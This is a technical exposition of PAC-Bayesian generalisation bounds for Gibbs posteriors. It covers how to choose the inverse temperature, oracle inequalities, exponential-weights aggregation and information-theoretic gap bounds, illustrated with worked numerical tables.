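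The simplest remedy is to build the prior from one part of the data and compute the bound on the rest. Alquier reports that María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues did this for neural networks on the MNIST digits. They obtained an error bound of 2.79% for networks whose test error was about 2%.

### Minimising the linear bound

For fixed β, the terms β/(8n) and ln(1/δ)/β don't depend on ρ. What remains is E_ρ[L̂] + KL(ρ, π)/β, the penalised training error that G_β minimises. The smallest value of the bound is therefore

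−(1/β) ln Z_β + β/(8n) + ln(1/δ)/β.

For the hypotheses A, B and C, with n = 100 and δ = 0.05, this gives:

| β | −(1/β) ln Z_β | β/(8n) | ln(1/δ)/β | Bound on the average population risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.094 | 0.013 | 0.300 | 0.41 |
| 56 | 0.083 | 0.070 | 0.053 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.072 | 0.125 | 0.030 | 0.23 |
| 200 | 0.062 | 0.250 | 0.015 | 0.33 |
| 800 | 0.053 | 1.000 | 0.004 | 1.06 |

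At β = 100 the mean training error is 0.053 and the bound is 0.23. Much of the difference is due to the small sample, since Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 0.17 even for a single hypothesis fixed in advance with 5% training error.

The first column falls towards the minimum training error as β grows, but β/(8n) grows without limit, so the bound exceeds 1 for any data once β reaches 8n. Although G_β minimises the bound at each β, the bound therefore gives no useful guarantee in the limit where draws from G_β concentrate on the ERM solutions. With 10,000 examples and the same training errors, the bound is lowest, at 0.066, when β is only about 650.

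This limitation comes from using the same β in the bound and in the Gibbs distribution. The theorem covers every ρ, so a learner can choose the two values separately. The limiting distribution, with 0.9 on B and 0.1 on C, has a KL divergence of 2.30 from the prior. With β = 65 in the bound, its guaranteed risk is 0.21, the same as the best entry in the table. This works because the prior gives the empirical minimisers probability 0.1. If it gave them probability zero, the divergence would tend to infinity as the distribution cooled.

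Hoeffding's lemma is also wasteful when the errors are small, because a hypothesis that rarely errs has a much smaller variance than 1/4. Alquier quotes a sharper bound from *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*. Writing X for E_ρ[L̂] + (KL(ρ, π) + ln(1/δ))/β, it is

E_ρ[L] ≤ ( 1 − exp(−βX/n) ) / ( 1 − exp(−β/n) ).

The right-hand side increases with X, so G_β also minimises this bound. The bound is 0.15 at β = 100, where the linear bound is 0.23, and 0.42 at β = 1,000, where the linear bound is above 1. It still tends to 1 as β grows if the minimum training error is above zero.

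### Counting hypotheses or measuring volume

With a uniform prior on M hypotheses, −(1/β) ln Z_β is at most the lowest training error plus ln(M)/β. The resulting bound is smallest at β = √(8n ln(M/δ)), where it equals the union bound for ERM. (Alquier's text has the logarithm in the denominator, which is a misprint.) For the 100 classifiers, the Gibbs distribution at β ≈ 247 therefore has the same guarantee as ERM, 0.322.

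Alquier then considers a small neural network with 1,000,100 weights, each either −1 or +1, trained on 10,000 images. If some setting of the weights classifies every image correctly, counting all 2^1,000,100 settings gives an upper bound of about 5.9 on the error rate (Alquier prints 13.58), which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. With a million images the bound would be 0.59, which is still higher than the error rate from tossing a coin.

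The calculation is so poor because it counts only one good setting, whereas the partition function includes all of them. If one in 10²⁰ settings classified every image correctly, Z_β would be at least 10⁻²⁰ at every β, and the linear bound at β ≈ 2,000 would be about 0.05. So the guarantee depends on the prior volume of the hypotheses that fit, and the total number of hypotheses matters only when very few of them fit. However, a volume of 10⁻²⁰ is too small to measure by drawing settings at random.

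### Bounds without a separate β

If the learner could choose β in the linear bound separately for each ρ, the best choice would turn the last two terms into √( (KL(ρ, π) + ln(1/δ))/(2n) ). McAllester's 1999 theorem has almost this form, with extra terms for the freedom to choose ρ afterwards. As Alquier states it, every ρ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E_ρ[L] ≤ E_ρ[L̂] + √( ( KL(ρ, π) + ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln n + 8 )/(2n − 1) ).

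For G₁₀₀ in the example, this gives 0.40. Later proofs replaced the fraction by (KL(ρ, π) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n), which lowers the bound to 0.25.

The tightest of the standard forms compares the two error rates using the KL divergence between two biased coins. If one coin lands heads with probability p and the other with probability q, the divergence is

κ(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ).

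Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, credit the theorem to Matthias Seeger (2002), with an improvement by Andreas Maurer (2004). With probability at least 1 − δ, every ρ satisfies

κ( E_ρ[L̂], E_ρ[L] ) ≤ ( KL(ρ, π) + ln(2√n/δ) )/n.

The proof has the same steps, with n × κ(L̂(h), L(h)) in place of β(L(h) − L̂(h)), so β does not appear. Maurer and colleagues explain that the average of the exponential is at most 2√n (for n of at least 8), and that the convexity of κ lets us move the average over hypotheses inside it.

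The bound on the risk is the largest q for which κ(p, q) is within the limit, where p is the mean training error. The square-root form follows because κ(p, q) is at least 2(p − q)². The κ form improves on the square-root form most when the training error is zero. Then κ(0, q) = −ln(1 − q), so the bound shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. For example, if KL(ρ, π) + ln(2√n/δ) is 8 and n is 100, the square-root form gives 0.20 and the κ form gives 0.077.

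For the running example at δ = 0.05, with the improved constants in the square-root form:

| β in the Gibbs distribution | Mean training error | KL(G_β, π) | Square-root bound | κ bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0950 | 0 | 0.268 | 0.227 |
| 44 | 0.0750 | 0.51 | 0.255 | 0.205 |
| 100 | 0.0529 | 1.96 | 0.252 | 0.189 |
| ∞ | 0.0500 | 2.30 | 0.254 | 0.188 |

The bounds in each column hold simultaneously, since the theorems cover every ρ. The κ theorem also gives a lower limit, because κ(p, q) is also large when q is far below p. For G₁₀₀, the average population risk lies between 0.005 and 0.189. Bastian and colleagues need both limits to bound the difference between a classifier's error rates for two groups of people.

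Gibbs distributions minimise these bounds as well. Both bounds increase with the mean training error and with the KL divergence. As shown earlier, no distribution within a given KL budget has a lower mean training error than the Gibbs distribution that uses up the budget (or than the limiting distribution, if the budget is larger than it needs). Replacing any ρ by that distribution can therefore only lower the bound, so the best ρ is some G_β or the limit. The difference from the linear bound is that β is now a result of the minimisation. For the κ bound, setting the derivative to zero gives

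β = n × ln( q(1 − p)/(p(1 − q)) ),

where p is the mean training error and q is the bound. This is about 148 in the example, above the sample size, while the linear bound is lowest at 56. The preference is weak, because the κ bound is almost the same at β = 100 as in the limit.

Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, study a rule that replaces the mean training error with its entropy, which is a curved function of that error. They find that if the prior's mean training error is below 1/2, the solution is again a Gibbs distribution with the ordinary training error in the exponent.

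### The average over draws and a single draw

All the bounds so far limit E_ρ[L], the average population risk over draws from ρ. This is the error rate of a learner who draws a new hypothesis for every prediction. A learner who draws once and keeps the result could do much worse, since an average risk of 0.2 is compatible with one hypothesis in five being wrong every time.

Rivasplata and colleagues prove a version for one draw. Let a learning algorithm turn each sample into a distribution ρ, and draw h from it. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw,

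L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + β/(8n) + ( ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) + ln(1/δ) )/β.

For a single hypothesis h drawn from ρ, the bound contains the log density ratio log(ρ(h)/π(h)) instead of the KL divergence, which is the average of that log ratio under ρ. The proof applies Markov's inequality to exp(β(L(h) − L̂(h))) × π(h)/ρ(h). The factor π(h)/ρ(h) turns an average under ρ into an average under the prior π, so the mean of this quantity is at most exp(β²/(8n)), as before.

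For the Gibbs distribution, ln(G_β(h)/π(h)) is −βL̂(h) − ln Z_β, so the training error cancels on the right-hand side, which is then the same for every h and equals the bound on the average. At β = 100 it is 0.23 whether the learner draws A, B or C. The κ form gives slightly different values, 0.193 for A and 0.187 for B and C.

The single-draw guarantee is weaker than the usual average bound in two ways. First, it applies to one algorithm fixed in advance, while the average bound covers every ρ at once. A learner who draws ten hypotheses and keeps the one with the fewest training errors is running a different algorithm, with a different ρ. Second, δ covers the sample and the draw together, so the proportion of bad draws may be much higher than δ for some samples. With δ = 0.0025, for at least 95% of samples, at least 95% of draws satisfy the bound. At β = 100, this adds 0.03 to the bound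 compared with δ = 0.05.

Maurer and colleagues state both versions in their Theorem 2.1. Part (ii), for the average, has 1/δ where it should have ln(1/δ), but the restatement in their appendix is correct. The printed inequality is still true, because 1/δ is larger than ln(1/δ), but it is much weaker than the one they prove. At δ = 0.05, the two terms are 20 and 3.0.

To get a predictor without randomness, one can let the hypotheses vote, each weighted by its probability under ρ. Bastian and colleagues recall the simplest guarantee, that with two possible labels the vote's error is at most twice the average error. This holds because whenever the vote is wrong, hypotheses with at least half the total weight are wrong. For G₁₀₀, the κ bound then limits the vote's error to 0.38. The vote's error is often much lower, but the factor of 2 allows for the worst case.

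### Choosing β after seeing the data

The linear theorem holds for a β fixed in advance. The entry of 0.21 at β = 56 in the first table is therefore valid only if the learner chose 56 before seeing the sample. Someone who computes the whole table and picks the lowest entry is again selecting for luck, this time in W, which varies with β.

Alquier solves this by fixing a finite grid of K values of β in advance and applying a union bound over them. The theorem then holds for every ρ and every β in the grid, with ln(K/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). A grid of the whole numbers from 1 to n adds ln n to the numerator. A geometric grid of 1, e, e², ... up to n has only about ln n values, so it adds about ln(ln n).

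| Choice of β in the example | Term replacing ln(1/δ) = 3.0 | Lowest bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 56 in advance | 3.0 | 0.207 |
| Geometric grid (5 values) | 4.6 | 0.236 |
| Whole numbers from 1 to 100 | 7.6 | 0.271 |

The κ form needs no grid, but the term ln(2√n) plays a similar role and equals 3.0 in the example.

Alquier points out that the choice of β matters more for the Gibbs distribution than for ERM. The linear theorem also gives a guarantee for ERM, but there β appears only in the bound, so a bad choice doesn't change the chosen hypothesis. With the Gibbs distribution, β also determines how often each hypothesis is drawn. The geometric grid leads to β ≈ 55, where 37% of draws are A, which makes twice as many training errors as B or C. At β ≈ 148, which minimises the κ bound, only about 0.5% of draws are A.

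## How close does it come to the best hypothesis, and at which temperature?

A learner who computes a bound of 0.322 for one of 100 classifiers knows that its error rate is probably below that, but not whether another classifier in the set would do much better. An *oracle inequality* compares the predictor with the best hypothesis in the set, which only an oracle who knew every population risk could identify. The learner can't compute the right-hand side, but the inequality shows how fast the excess risk shrinks with more data and which β to use.

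### Deriving the oracle inequality

The inequality comes out of the proof of the linear PAC-Bayes theorem. That proof showed that the exponential of

β( E_ρ[L] − E_ρ[L̂] ) − KL(ρ, π) − β²/(8n)

is at most 1 on average over training samples, even if the learner picks ρ after seeing the sample. The exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponential, so the expression itself is at most 0 on average. With ρ = G_β, this gives

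average of E_{G_β}[L] ≤ average of ( E_{G_β}[L̂] + KL(G_β, π)/β ) + β/(8n),

where both averages are over samples. G_β minimises the expression in brackets, so putting any other ρ there can only increase it. If ρ doesn't depend on the sample, its mean training error is E_ρ[L] on average. Hence, for every β fixed in advance,

average of E_{G_β}[L] ≤ min over ρ of ( E_ρ[L] + KL(ρ, π)/β ) + β/(8n).

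The best ρ on the right is a Gibbs distribution with the population risk in the exponent, and the minimum is −(1/β) ln E_π[exp(−βL)].

### Gibbs and ERM on a finite set

Suppose there are M hypotheses with a uniform prior, and h* is the best of them. Putting all of ρ on h* costs ln M, so the excess risk of G_β is at most

ln M/β + β/(8n)

on average. This is smallest at β = √(8n ln M), where it equals √(ln M/(2n)). For 100 classifiers and 1,000 examples, β is about 192 and the excess risk is at most 0.048. The learner can set this β before seeing any data, because it depends only on n and M.

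ERM has the same guarantee. Its training error is no higher than that of h*, and its generalisation gap is no larger than the largest gap among the M hypotheses, which is at most √(ln M/(2n)) on average. For the high-probability bound, we split δ = 0.05 between two inequalities. The union bound limits the gap of all 100 classifiers to 0.064, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the amount by which the training error of h* exceeds its true error to 0.043. The total is 0.107, the same as for the Gibbs distribution at β ≈ 258.

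ERM has the advantage that there is no β to get wrong. The Gibbs distribution has a better bound when several hypotheses are tied for best or when the prior favours the best one. If 20 of the 100 classifiers are tied for best, ρ can spread over all of them, so its KL divergence from the prior is ln 5 instead of ln 100, and at β = 192 the bound falls from 0.048 to 0.032. *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (2017) notes that better prior knowledge of the best hypothesis reduces the number of examples needed for a given excess risk. By the formula above, an excess risk of 0.05 takes about 920 examples if h* has prior probability 1/100 and about 140 if it has 1/2, with β tuned in each case.

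### When β should grow in proportion to n

The term β/(8n) allows for the worst possible variance of a loss between 0 and 1. But to compare h with h*, only the difference between their losses matters, and two rules that nearly always agree have a difference that is nearly always 0. The *Bernstein condition* bounds the variance of this difference by a multiple of its mean. A common version uses the mean square, which is at least as large as the variance, and requires a constant K such that every h satisfies

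average of (loss of h − loss of h*)² ≤ K × ( L(h) − L(h*) ).

If h* never errs, the condition holds under the 0-1 loss with K = 1. Suppose instead that h* is the true rule and a fraction ε of the labels are wrong at random. If h disagrees with h* on a fraction p of inputs, the left-hand side is p and the excess risk is (1 − 2ε)p, so K = 1/(1 − 2ε). With 20% wrong labels, K is 5/3.

The condition fails, or holds only with a very large K, when two very different rules are almost equally good. If h and h* disagree on 20% of inputs but their risks differ by 0.001, K has to be at least 200. The learner then needs a lot of data to tell them apart.

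Under the condition, Bernstein's inequality replaces Hoeffding's lemma in the proof. The penalty for chance is then proportional to the excess risk itself instead of being a constant. For β up to n/(2K) it uses up at most half of the excess risk, and the other half remains. This leads to the following bound for losses between 0 and 1, at β = n/max(2K, 1):

average excess risk of G_β ≤ 2 × min over ρ of ( E_ρ[L] − L(h*) + max(2K, 1) × KL(ρ, π)/n ).

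For M hypotheses and a uniform prior, the right-hand side is at most 2 max(2K, 1) ln M/n. The table compares the two guarantees for 100 classifiers with 20% wrong labels.

| n | β = √(8n ln M) | Excess risk, general bound | β = 0.3n | Excess risk, Bernstein bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61 | 0.152 | 30 | 0.307 |
| 1,000 | 192 | 0.048 | 300 | 0.031 |
| 10,000 | 607 | 0.015 | 3,000 | 0.0031 |
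| 100,000 | 1,919 | 0.0048 | 30,000 | 0.00031 |

If β stays at √(8n ln M), the Bernstein argument gives exactly the general bound, so the faster rate requires β to grow in proportion to n. Choosing such a β takes some knowledge of K, which depends on the unknown data distribution.

ERM also gets the faster rate when the set is finite. Its training error is at most that of h* and its divergence from the uniform prior is ln M, so the same proof bounds its excess risk by 2 max(2K, 1) ln M/n. When the set is infinite, ERM can do worse than the Gibbs distribution. In the earlier example of a true rule competing with random tables, the condition holds with K = 5/3 and the prior gives the true rule probability 1/2. The Gibbs distribution's excess risk at β = 0.3n is therefore at most 4.6/n, while ERM can return a table that has memorised the wrong labels.

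### Averaging the predictions instead of drawing one

For the squared loss, a learner can average the hypotheses' predictions, each weighted by its probability under G_β. This can do better than any single hypothesis. Lecué and Mendelson (2013), in *On the optimality of the aggregate with exponential weights for low temperatures*, showed that the averaged predictor can nevertheless be poor when β is too large. For β above some constant times n, they constructed a problem with only two hypotheses in which its average excess risk is at least of order 1/√n, although other methods achieve 1/n. Whether a smaller constant would fix this remained open until Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Aggregation with Exponential Weights is Optimal in Expectation*, proved that it does. For predictions and labels between 0 and 1 and any β up to n/4, the average excess risk is at most

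(n/β) × ln M/(n + 1).

At β = n/4, the bound is 4 ln M/(n + 1), or about 0.018 for M = 100 hypotheses and n = 1,000 examples. It does not require a Bernstein condition.

The proof adds one example, leaves out each of the n + 1 in turn and predicts it from the others. The average loss on the left-out example equals the population risk. Removing an example gives more weight to hypotheses that did badly on it, which makes the prediction worse, but averaging the hypotheses' predictions improves it because the squared loss is curved. When β is at most n/4, the improvement from averaging always outweighs the harm from removing the example.

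Temperature matters even with only two hypotheses, one that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1. If the label is 1 with probability 0.505, the second hypothesis has lower risk by 0.01. With 10,001 examples, about 16% of samples contain more zeros than ones, and ERM then picks the wrong hypothesis, so its average excess risk is about 0.0016. The averaged predictor's excess risk is about 0.0005 at β = 2n and about −0.008 at β = n/4, where it does better than either hypothesis. The improvement comes from the few samples in which zeros and ones are almost tied, where the averaged predictor predicts about 1/2 and its loss falls from about 1/2 to about 1/4.

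In the other samples, the predictor still puts nearly all its weight on one hypothesis, and in roughly one sample in six that hypothesis is the wrong one. So the predictor can do well on average and still have frequent small failures. Lecué and Mendelson prove that this happens in general, with an excess risk of order 1/√n with constant probability for all β above about √n ln n, and they advise against exponential weights in this setting. Høgsgaard and colleagues extend the negative result to smaller β. They also show that if β grows more slowly than n, even the average excess risk shrinks more slowly than the best possible rate.

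Under the Bernstein condition, the temperature matters much less. Lecué and Mendelson prove a rate of (ln M)/n at low temperatures too, both on average and with high probability. Their bound replaces ln M with roughly the logarithm of the number of nearly optimal hypotheses, so adding many bad hypotheses to the set increases the bound only slightly.

### Wang and Yang's bound

For continuous weights, prior volume again takes the place of ln M. One way to bound the risk of a single draw is to require that training error and population risk stay close for all hypotheses at once. *General Inequalities for Gibbs Posterior with Nonadditive Empirical Risk* (Li, Jiang and Tanner) does this for β proportional to n. It lets the two differ by a small percentage as well as a fixed amount, so the fixed amount can shrink almost like 1/n, compared with 1/√n in an earlier version without the percentage.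 In an example with p parameters, the rate is p ln n/n. The inequality also covers training errors that aren't averages over independent examples, such as the share of pairs that a ranking rule puts in the wrong order.

Wang and Yang avoid the requirement that all hypotheses behave well at once. They set β = ωn with a small constant ω. Write r(h) for the excess risk L(h) − L(h*). Their main assumption is that there are constants B and b such that, for every h and every t between −1/(2b) and 1/(2b),

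average of exp( t × (loss of h − loss of h* − r(h)) ) ≤ exp( t² B r(h)/2 ).

For small t, this reduces to the variance of the excess loss being at most B × r(h), so it includes the Bernstein condition. It also allows unbounded losses, as long as large values are rare enough.

If ω is below both 2/B and 1/(2b), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

E_{G_β}[r] ≤ 2/( (1 − ωB/2) ωn ) × ( −ln E_π[ exp(−½(1 + ωB/2) ωn r) ] + ln(2/δ) ).

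The proof applies the PAC-Bayes argument twice. The first application bounds the excess risk of G_β by its training error relative to h*, plus the divergence term. G_β minimises that sum, so the bound still holds if any fixed ρ replaces G_β in the sum. The second application bounds the relative training error of ρ by its excess risk, so the training error no longer appears. The best choice of ρ is again a Gibbs distribution, but with the population risk in the exponent.

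The bound contains the logarithm of a partition function in which r replaces the training error and the inverse temperature is roughly halved. This logarithm grows like λ ln n, where λ is the volume exponent of the population risk, so the excess risk is of order λ ln n/n. When the prior density is positive around the best parameters, λ is at most half the number of parameters and can be far smaller.

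For neural networks with rectified linear units, Wang and Yang use an upper bound on λ from Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023). If a smaller network generated the data, λ is at most half the number of weights and biases in that network. Suppose the data come from a network with 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and 1 output, which has 61 weights and biases. Then λ is at most 30.5, even if the learner trains a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and about a million weights and biases.

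The constants are large, however. For the squared loss with outputs between −1 and 1 and noise of variance 1, B is 36. The factor in front of the bracket is smallest at ω = 1/36, where it is 144/n. With a million examples and λ = 30.5, the leading term is 144 × 30.5 × ln(10⁶)/10⁶ ≈ 0.06, while the largest possible excess risk is 4. Replacing λ with half the parameter count of the large network would give about 1,000. With 10,000 examples, even the small λ gives a leading term of about 4, so the bound guarantees nothing.

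Their other application is *matrix completion*, in which the learner estimates a matrix from a sample of noisy entries. The true matrix has rank r, and the learner writes its estimate as a product of a d₁ × H matrix and an H × d₂ matrix, with H larger than r. When d₁ is much larger than d₂, they find

λ = ( H d₂ − H r + d₁ r )/2.

For 1,000 users, 20 films, H = 10 and a true rank of 2, λ is 1,090. Half the number of parameters is 5,100, and half the number of free parameters in a matrix of rank 2 is 1,018. Most of the price of choosing too large an H therefore disappears. (In one of the other cases, where H + d₁ + d₂ + r is odd, the printed formula has a sign error. For a product of two single weights whose true value is zero it gives λ = 1/4, but the correct value is 1/2.)

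The bound also contains a term that doesn't depend on n, and this term may dominate in the matrix example. Wang and Yang show that it is at most of order H²(d₁ + d₂) times a logarithm, which is about a million here, while λ ln n is about 11,000 at n = 20,000. Their estimate may be very loose, but as it stands the theorem gives the rate for very large n and little information about realistic sample sizes. For ReLU networks they leave the constant unspecified, and it could grow with the size of the network.

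Three assumptions matter most.

- The model contains the true function. Otherwise the moment condition can fail, and the small λ of a small true network is not available.
- The prior has positive density around the best parameters, on a bounded set of weights.
- β is at most a fixed fraction of n. In the example ω has to be below 1/18, so the theorem does not reach low temperature.

For classification with the logistic loss, they also assume that the probability of each label stays away from 0 and 1. Their proof checks the moment condition only for predictors close to the best one, but the theorem needs it wherever the prior puts probability. A larger B would fix this, because they bound the network's outputs. The learner can't use the bound as a certificate, because λ depends on unknown properties of the truth, such as the rank of the matrix.

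### The β that minimises population risk

All these bounds suggest values of β, but the β that minimises a bound needn't minimise the risk. In 2024, Bu, in *Towards Optimal Inverse Temperature in the Gibbs Algorithm*, derived an exact condition. Replacing L̂ by L in the earlier calculation of how G_β changes with β gives

d E_{G_β}[L]/dβ = −( covariance of L and L̂ under G_β ).

Cooling (raising β) reduces the population risk as long as training error and population risk have positive covariance under the current Gibbs distribution, meaning that hypotheses with lower training error also tend to have lower population risk. At the best finite β, this covariance is zero on average over training samples. If the average never reaches zero, the best β is infinite.

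Bu solves the case of estimating a mean with the squared loss. Take a single unknown number μ, a Gaussian prior with mean μ₀ and variance σ², and n observations with variance s². If s²/n is at most σ²/2, the best β is infinite. Otherwise it is

β = ( (μ − μ₀)² + σ²/2 ) / ( σ² (2s²/n − σ²) ).

With (μ − μ₀)² = 1, σ² = 1 and s² = 10, the best β is 1.5 for 10 observations, 4.5 for 15, 28.5 for 19, and infinite for 20 or more. Bu finds the same two regimes in a simulated linear regression with five weights. With 10 noisy examples, the population risk is lowest near β = 1, and with 100 cleaner examples, it keeps falling as β increases over the whole range tested.

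The infinite optimum is partly a result of drawing at random, because a higher β reduces the scatter of the draws. If the learner uses the mean of G_β as the estimate, the scatter disappears, and the same algebra gives a finite optimum for every n:

β = n (μ − μ₀)²/(2σ²s²).

In the example this is n/20. When the prior is accurate, meaning that (μ − μ₀)² is about σ², the formula becomes n/(2s²), the β of Bayes' rule with the correct noise variance.

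These formulas depend on the noise variance and on how far the prior mean is from the truth, and the learner doesn't know the latter. The covariance is easier to estimate. Bu's identity holds for any fixed training and test set, so a learner who can sample from G_β can compute the training and validation loss of each draw and raise β until their covariance reaches zero. In practice people often do something similar by cross-validation, which *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025) lists as one of the two usual methods. The other is to tune β until the intervals that contain, say, 95% of the posterior probability also contain the true value in 95% of datasets, which may give a different β.

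Another proposal is to choose β without validation data, by checking whether data simulated from the fitted model look like the observed data. The learner takes the smallest β at which the check doesn't reject the model. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) reports that this method fails in Gaussian models. Linear regression with known noise variance and a flat prior shows why. The posterior mean is the least-squares fit at every β, and the simulated residuals always have the variance of the assumed noise, so β doesn't affect the result of the check.

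*Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) cites a result that, if β/n stays bounded, the predictions averaged over the posterior converge to those of the maximum likelihood estimate as n grows. When n is large, predictive performance may therefore barely depend on β/n, in which case the data contain little information about which value to choose.

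## What can be guaranteed for any data, and why does it fail once β exceeds the sample size?

Some guarantees for the Gibbs distribution depend only on β, the number of examples n and the range of the loss. They hold for every data source, set of hypotheses and prior, so a learner can calculate them before collecting any data. For losses between 0 and 1, one such guarantee is that the generalisation gap of a draw from G_β, averaged over training sets, is at most β/(2n). With 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.005 at β = 100 and 0.5 at β = 10,000. A bound of 0.5 is useless for yes-or-no predictions, since guessing by coin toss already has a population risk of 1/2.

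### An exact formula for the average gap

The bound follows from an exact formula. Suppose two independent training sets S and S′, with n examples each, come from the same source. Let G_S and G_S′ be their Gibbs distributions, with the same prior and the same β. The definition gives

ln( G_S(h)/G_S′(h) ) = β( L̂′(h) − L̂(h) ) + ln Z′ − ln Z,

where L̂′ and Z′ belong to S′. Averaging over hypotheses drawn from G_S turns the left-hand side into KL(G_S, G_S′). Now average over both training sets. The terms ln Z′ and ln Z have the same average, so they cancel. The draw h depends only on S, so its error on S′ is on average its population risk. Hence

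average of KL(G_S, G_S′) = β × average of ( E_{G_S}[L] − E_{G_S}[L̂] ).

*The Method of Gaps* (2024) states that the average gap is 1/β times the average divergence between the Gibbs distributions of two independent training sets. The average gap can't be negative, and it is zero only if the training set doesn't affect the Gibbs distribution.

*Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm* expresses the same quantity through information measures. Let P be the average of G_S over all possible training sets. The average of KL(G_S, P) is the *mutual information* between the hypothesis and the training set, which measures how much the draw depends on the data. The average of KL(P, G_S) is the *lautum information* ("mutual" spelt backwards). Since ln(G_S/G_S′) = ln(G_S/P) + ln(P/G_S′), the average divergence between the two Gibbs distributions is the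 sum of these two quantities, the *symmetrised KL information* I_SKL. Therefore

average gap = I_SKL(h; S)/β.

The formula requires only a non-negative loss. It also holds when the examples depend on one another, if we define the population risk as the average error on a fresh dataset of the same kind.

The division by β does not mean that cooling shrinks the gap, because the information grows too. In the paper's mean-estimation example, with prior variance σ² and n observations of variance s², the result for a single unknown number is

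average gap = (2s²/n) × 2βσ²/(1 + 2βσ²).

With s² = 10, σ² = 1 and n = 20, the gap is 0.5 at β = 0.5 and 0.95 at β = 10. As β grows, it tends to 1, the gap of the sample mean, which is the ERM solution.

### From the formula to β/(2n)

A learner can't normally evaluate the exact formula, because P averages over all the training sets that an unknown source could have produced. A bound on the mutual information avoids this problem. P does not depend on the particular sample, so it can serve as the prior in the PAC-Bayes proof. For any algorithm and every t > 0, this gives

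average gap ≤ I/t + t/(8n),

where I is the mutual information. The best choice of t turns the right-hand side into √(I/(2n)).

The Gibbs distribution also satisfies an inequality in the other direction. Lautum information is never negative, so the exact formula implies that I is at most β times the average gap. Substituting this gives

average gap ≤ √( β × average gap/(2n) ),

and squaring both sides and dividing by the average gap gives β/(2n). For a loss between a and b, the bound is (b − a)² times as large.

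The constant 1/2 can be improved when n is large. Zhu and Bu (2024), in *Information-theoretic Analysis of the Gibbs Algorithm*, prove that if β stays fixed while n grows, mutual and lautum information become equal. The bound then approaches β/(4n). They also find the limiting value of the gap itself:

n × average gap → β × average over examples z of the variance of ( loss of h on z − L(h) ).

The variance is over hypotheses h drawn from the Gibbs distribution with the population risk in the exponent. If all the likely hypotheses make the same mistakes, this variance is small and so is the gap.

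One of their examples reaches the constant 1/4. In an equivalent form, a learner sees n tosses of a fair coin and guesses the next one, with equal prior probability on the hypotheses "heads" and "tails". For n = 100, the gap is as follows.

| β | Average gap | β/(4n) | β/(2n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.039 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| ∞ | 0.040 | ∞ | ∞ |

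The true gap levels off because there are only two hypotheses to choose from. The bounds don't depend on the number of hypotheses, so they keep growing.

### Changing one example

The dependence on β/n also follows from *stability*, which means that no single example has much influence on the result. Replacing one training example changes every training error by at most 1/n, so it changes every exponent by at most β/n and Z_β by a factor of at most exp(β/n). Each hypothesis's log-probability therefore changes by at most 2β/n. With 10,000 examples and β = 1,000, no probability changes by a factor of more than e^0.2 ≈ 1.22. At β = 100,000 the bound is e^20, or about 485 million.

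This property is a form of differential privacy. *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* uses it to show that the mutual information is at most 2β. This alone bounds the gap by √(β/n), which is much weaker than β/(2n) when β is small compared with n. At β = n/100, the two bounds are 0.1 and 0.005.

A second exact formula in *Information-theoretic Characterizations* also gives the stronger bound. The average gap equals the average of D₁ + … + Dₙ, divided by 2β, where Dᵢ is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the Gibbs distributions before and after replacing example i with a fresh one. The log ratio of these two distributions varies over a range of width at most 2β/n, so Hoeffding's lemma limits each divergence to (2β/n)²/8 = β²/(2n²). Each Dᵢ is therefore at most β²/n², and the average gap is at most n(β²/n²)/(2β) = β/(2n).

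There is also a version for a single draw that holds with high probability. If the loss is between 0 and 1, Z_β is at least exp(−β), so no hypothesis can have more than exp(β) times its prior density. Maurer puts this into the κ form of the PAC-Bayes bound and obtains, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the draw,

κ( L̂(h), L(h) ) ≤ ( β + ln(2√n/δ) )/n.

For n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and a draw with no training errors, the bound limits the draw's population risk to 0.096 at β = 1,000 and to 0.63 at β = 10,000. The bound passes 1/2 when β is about 0.69n.

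### The random-label argument

No proof could extend these guarantees far beyond β = n, because they must also hold when there is nothing to learn. Suppose each label is a fair coin toss, independent of the input. Every rule then has a population risk of 1/2, and any fit to the training labels is memorisation.

The random tables from the earlier example show how large the gap gets when the prior contains nothing else. Under that prior, a table's answer for a given training example is right or wrong with equal probability, and the Gibbs distribution multiplies the weight of a wrong answer by exp(−β/n). The examples don't interact, so the mean training error is 1/(1 + exp(β/n)), and the gap is

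1/2 − 1/(1 + exp(β/n)).

| β/n | Mean training error | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.231 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.482 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.49995 |

Any bound on the average gap that uses only β, n and the range of the loss must be at least as large as the value in the last column. At β = 4n, such a bound can't guarantee an average risk below 0.48, even for a learner that makes no training errors and has a true error of 1%. When β/n is small, the gap in this example is close to β/(4n), so the order β/n is correct and only the constant can be improved.

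Neural networks are less extreme than random tables, but they can also memorise. Maurer and colleagues found in experiments that networks reached a training error of about 0.1 or less on random labels at β = 8n. They conclude that bounds of order β/n are vacuous for such models once β exceeds n.

Below that range, the same bounds limit memorisation. At β = n/10, the average gap is at most 0.05, so the mean training error on random labels is at least 0.45 on average, however rich the model is. A much lower training error at that temperature is evidence that the labels are related to the inputs.

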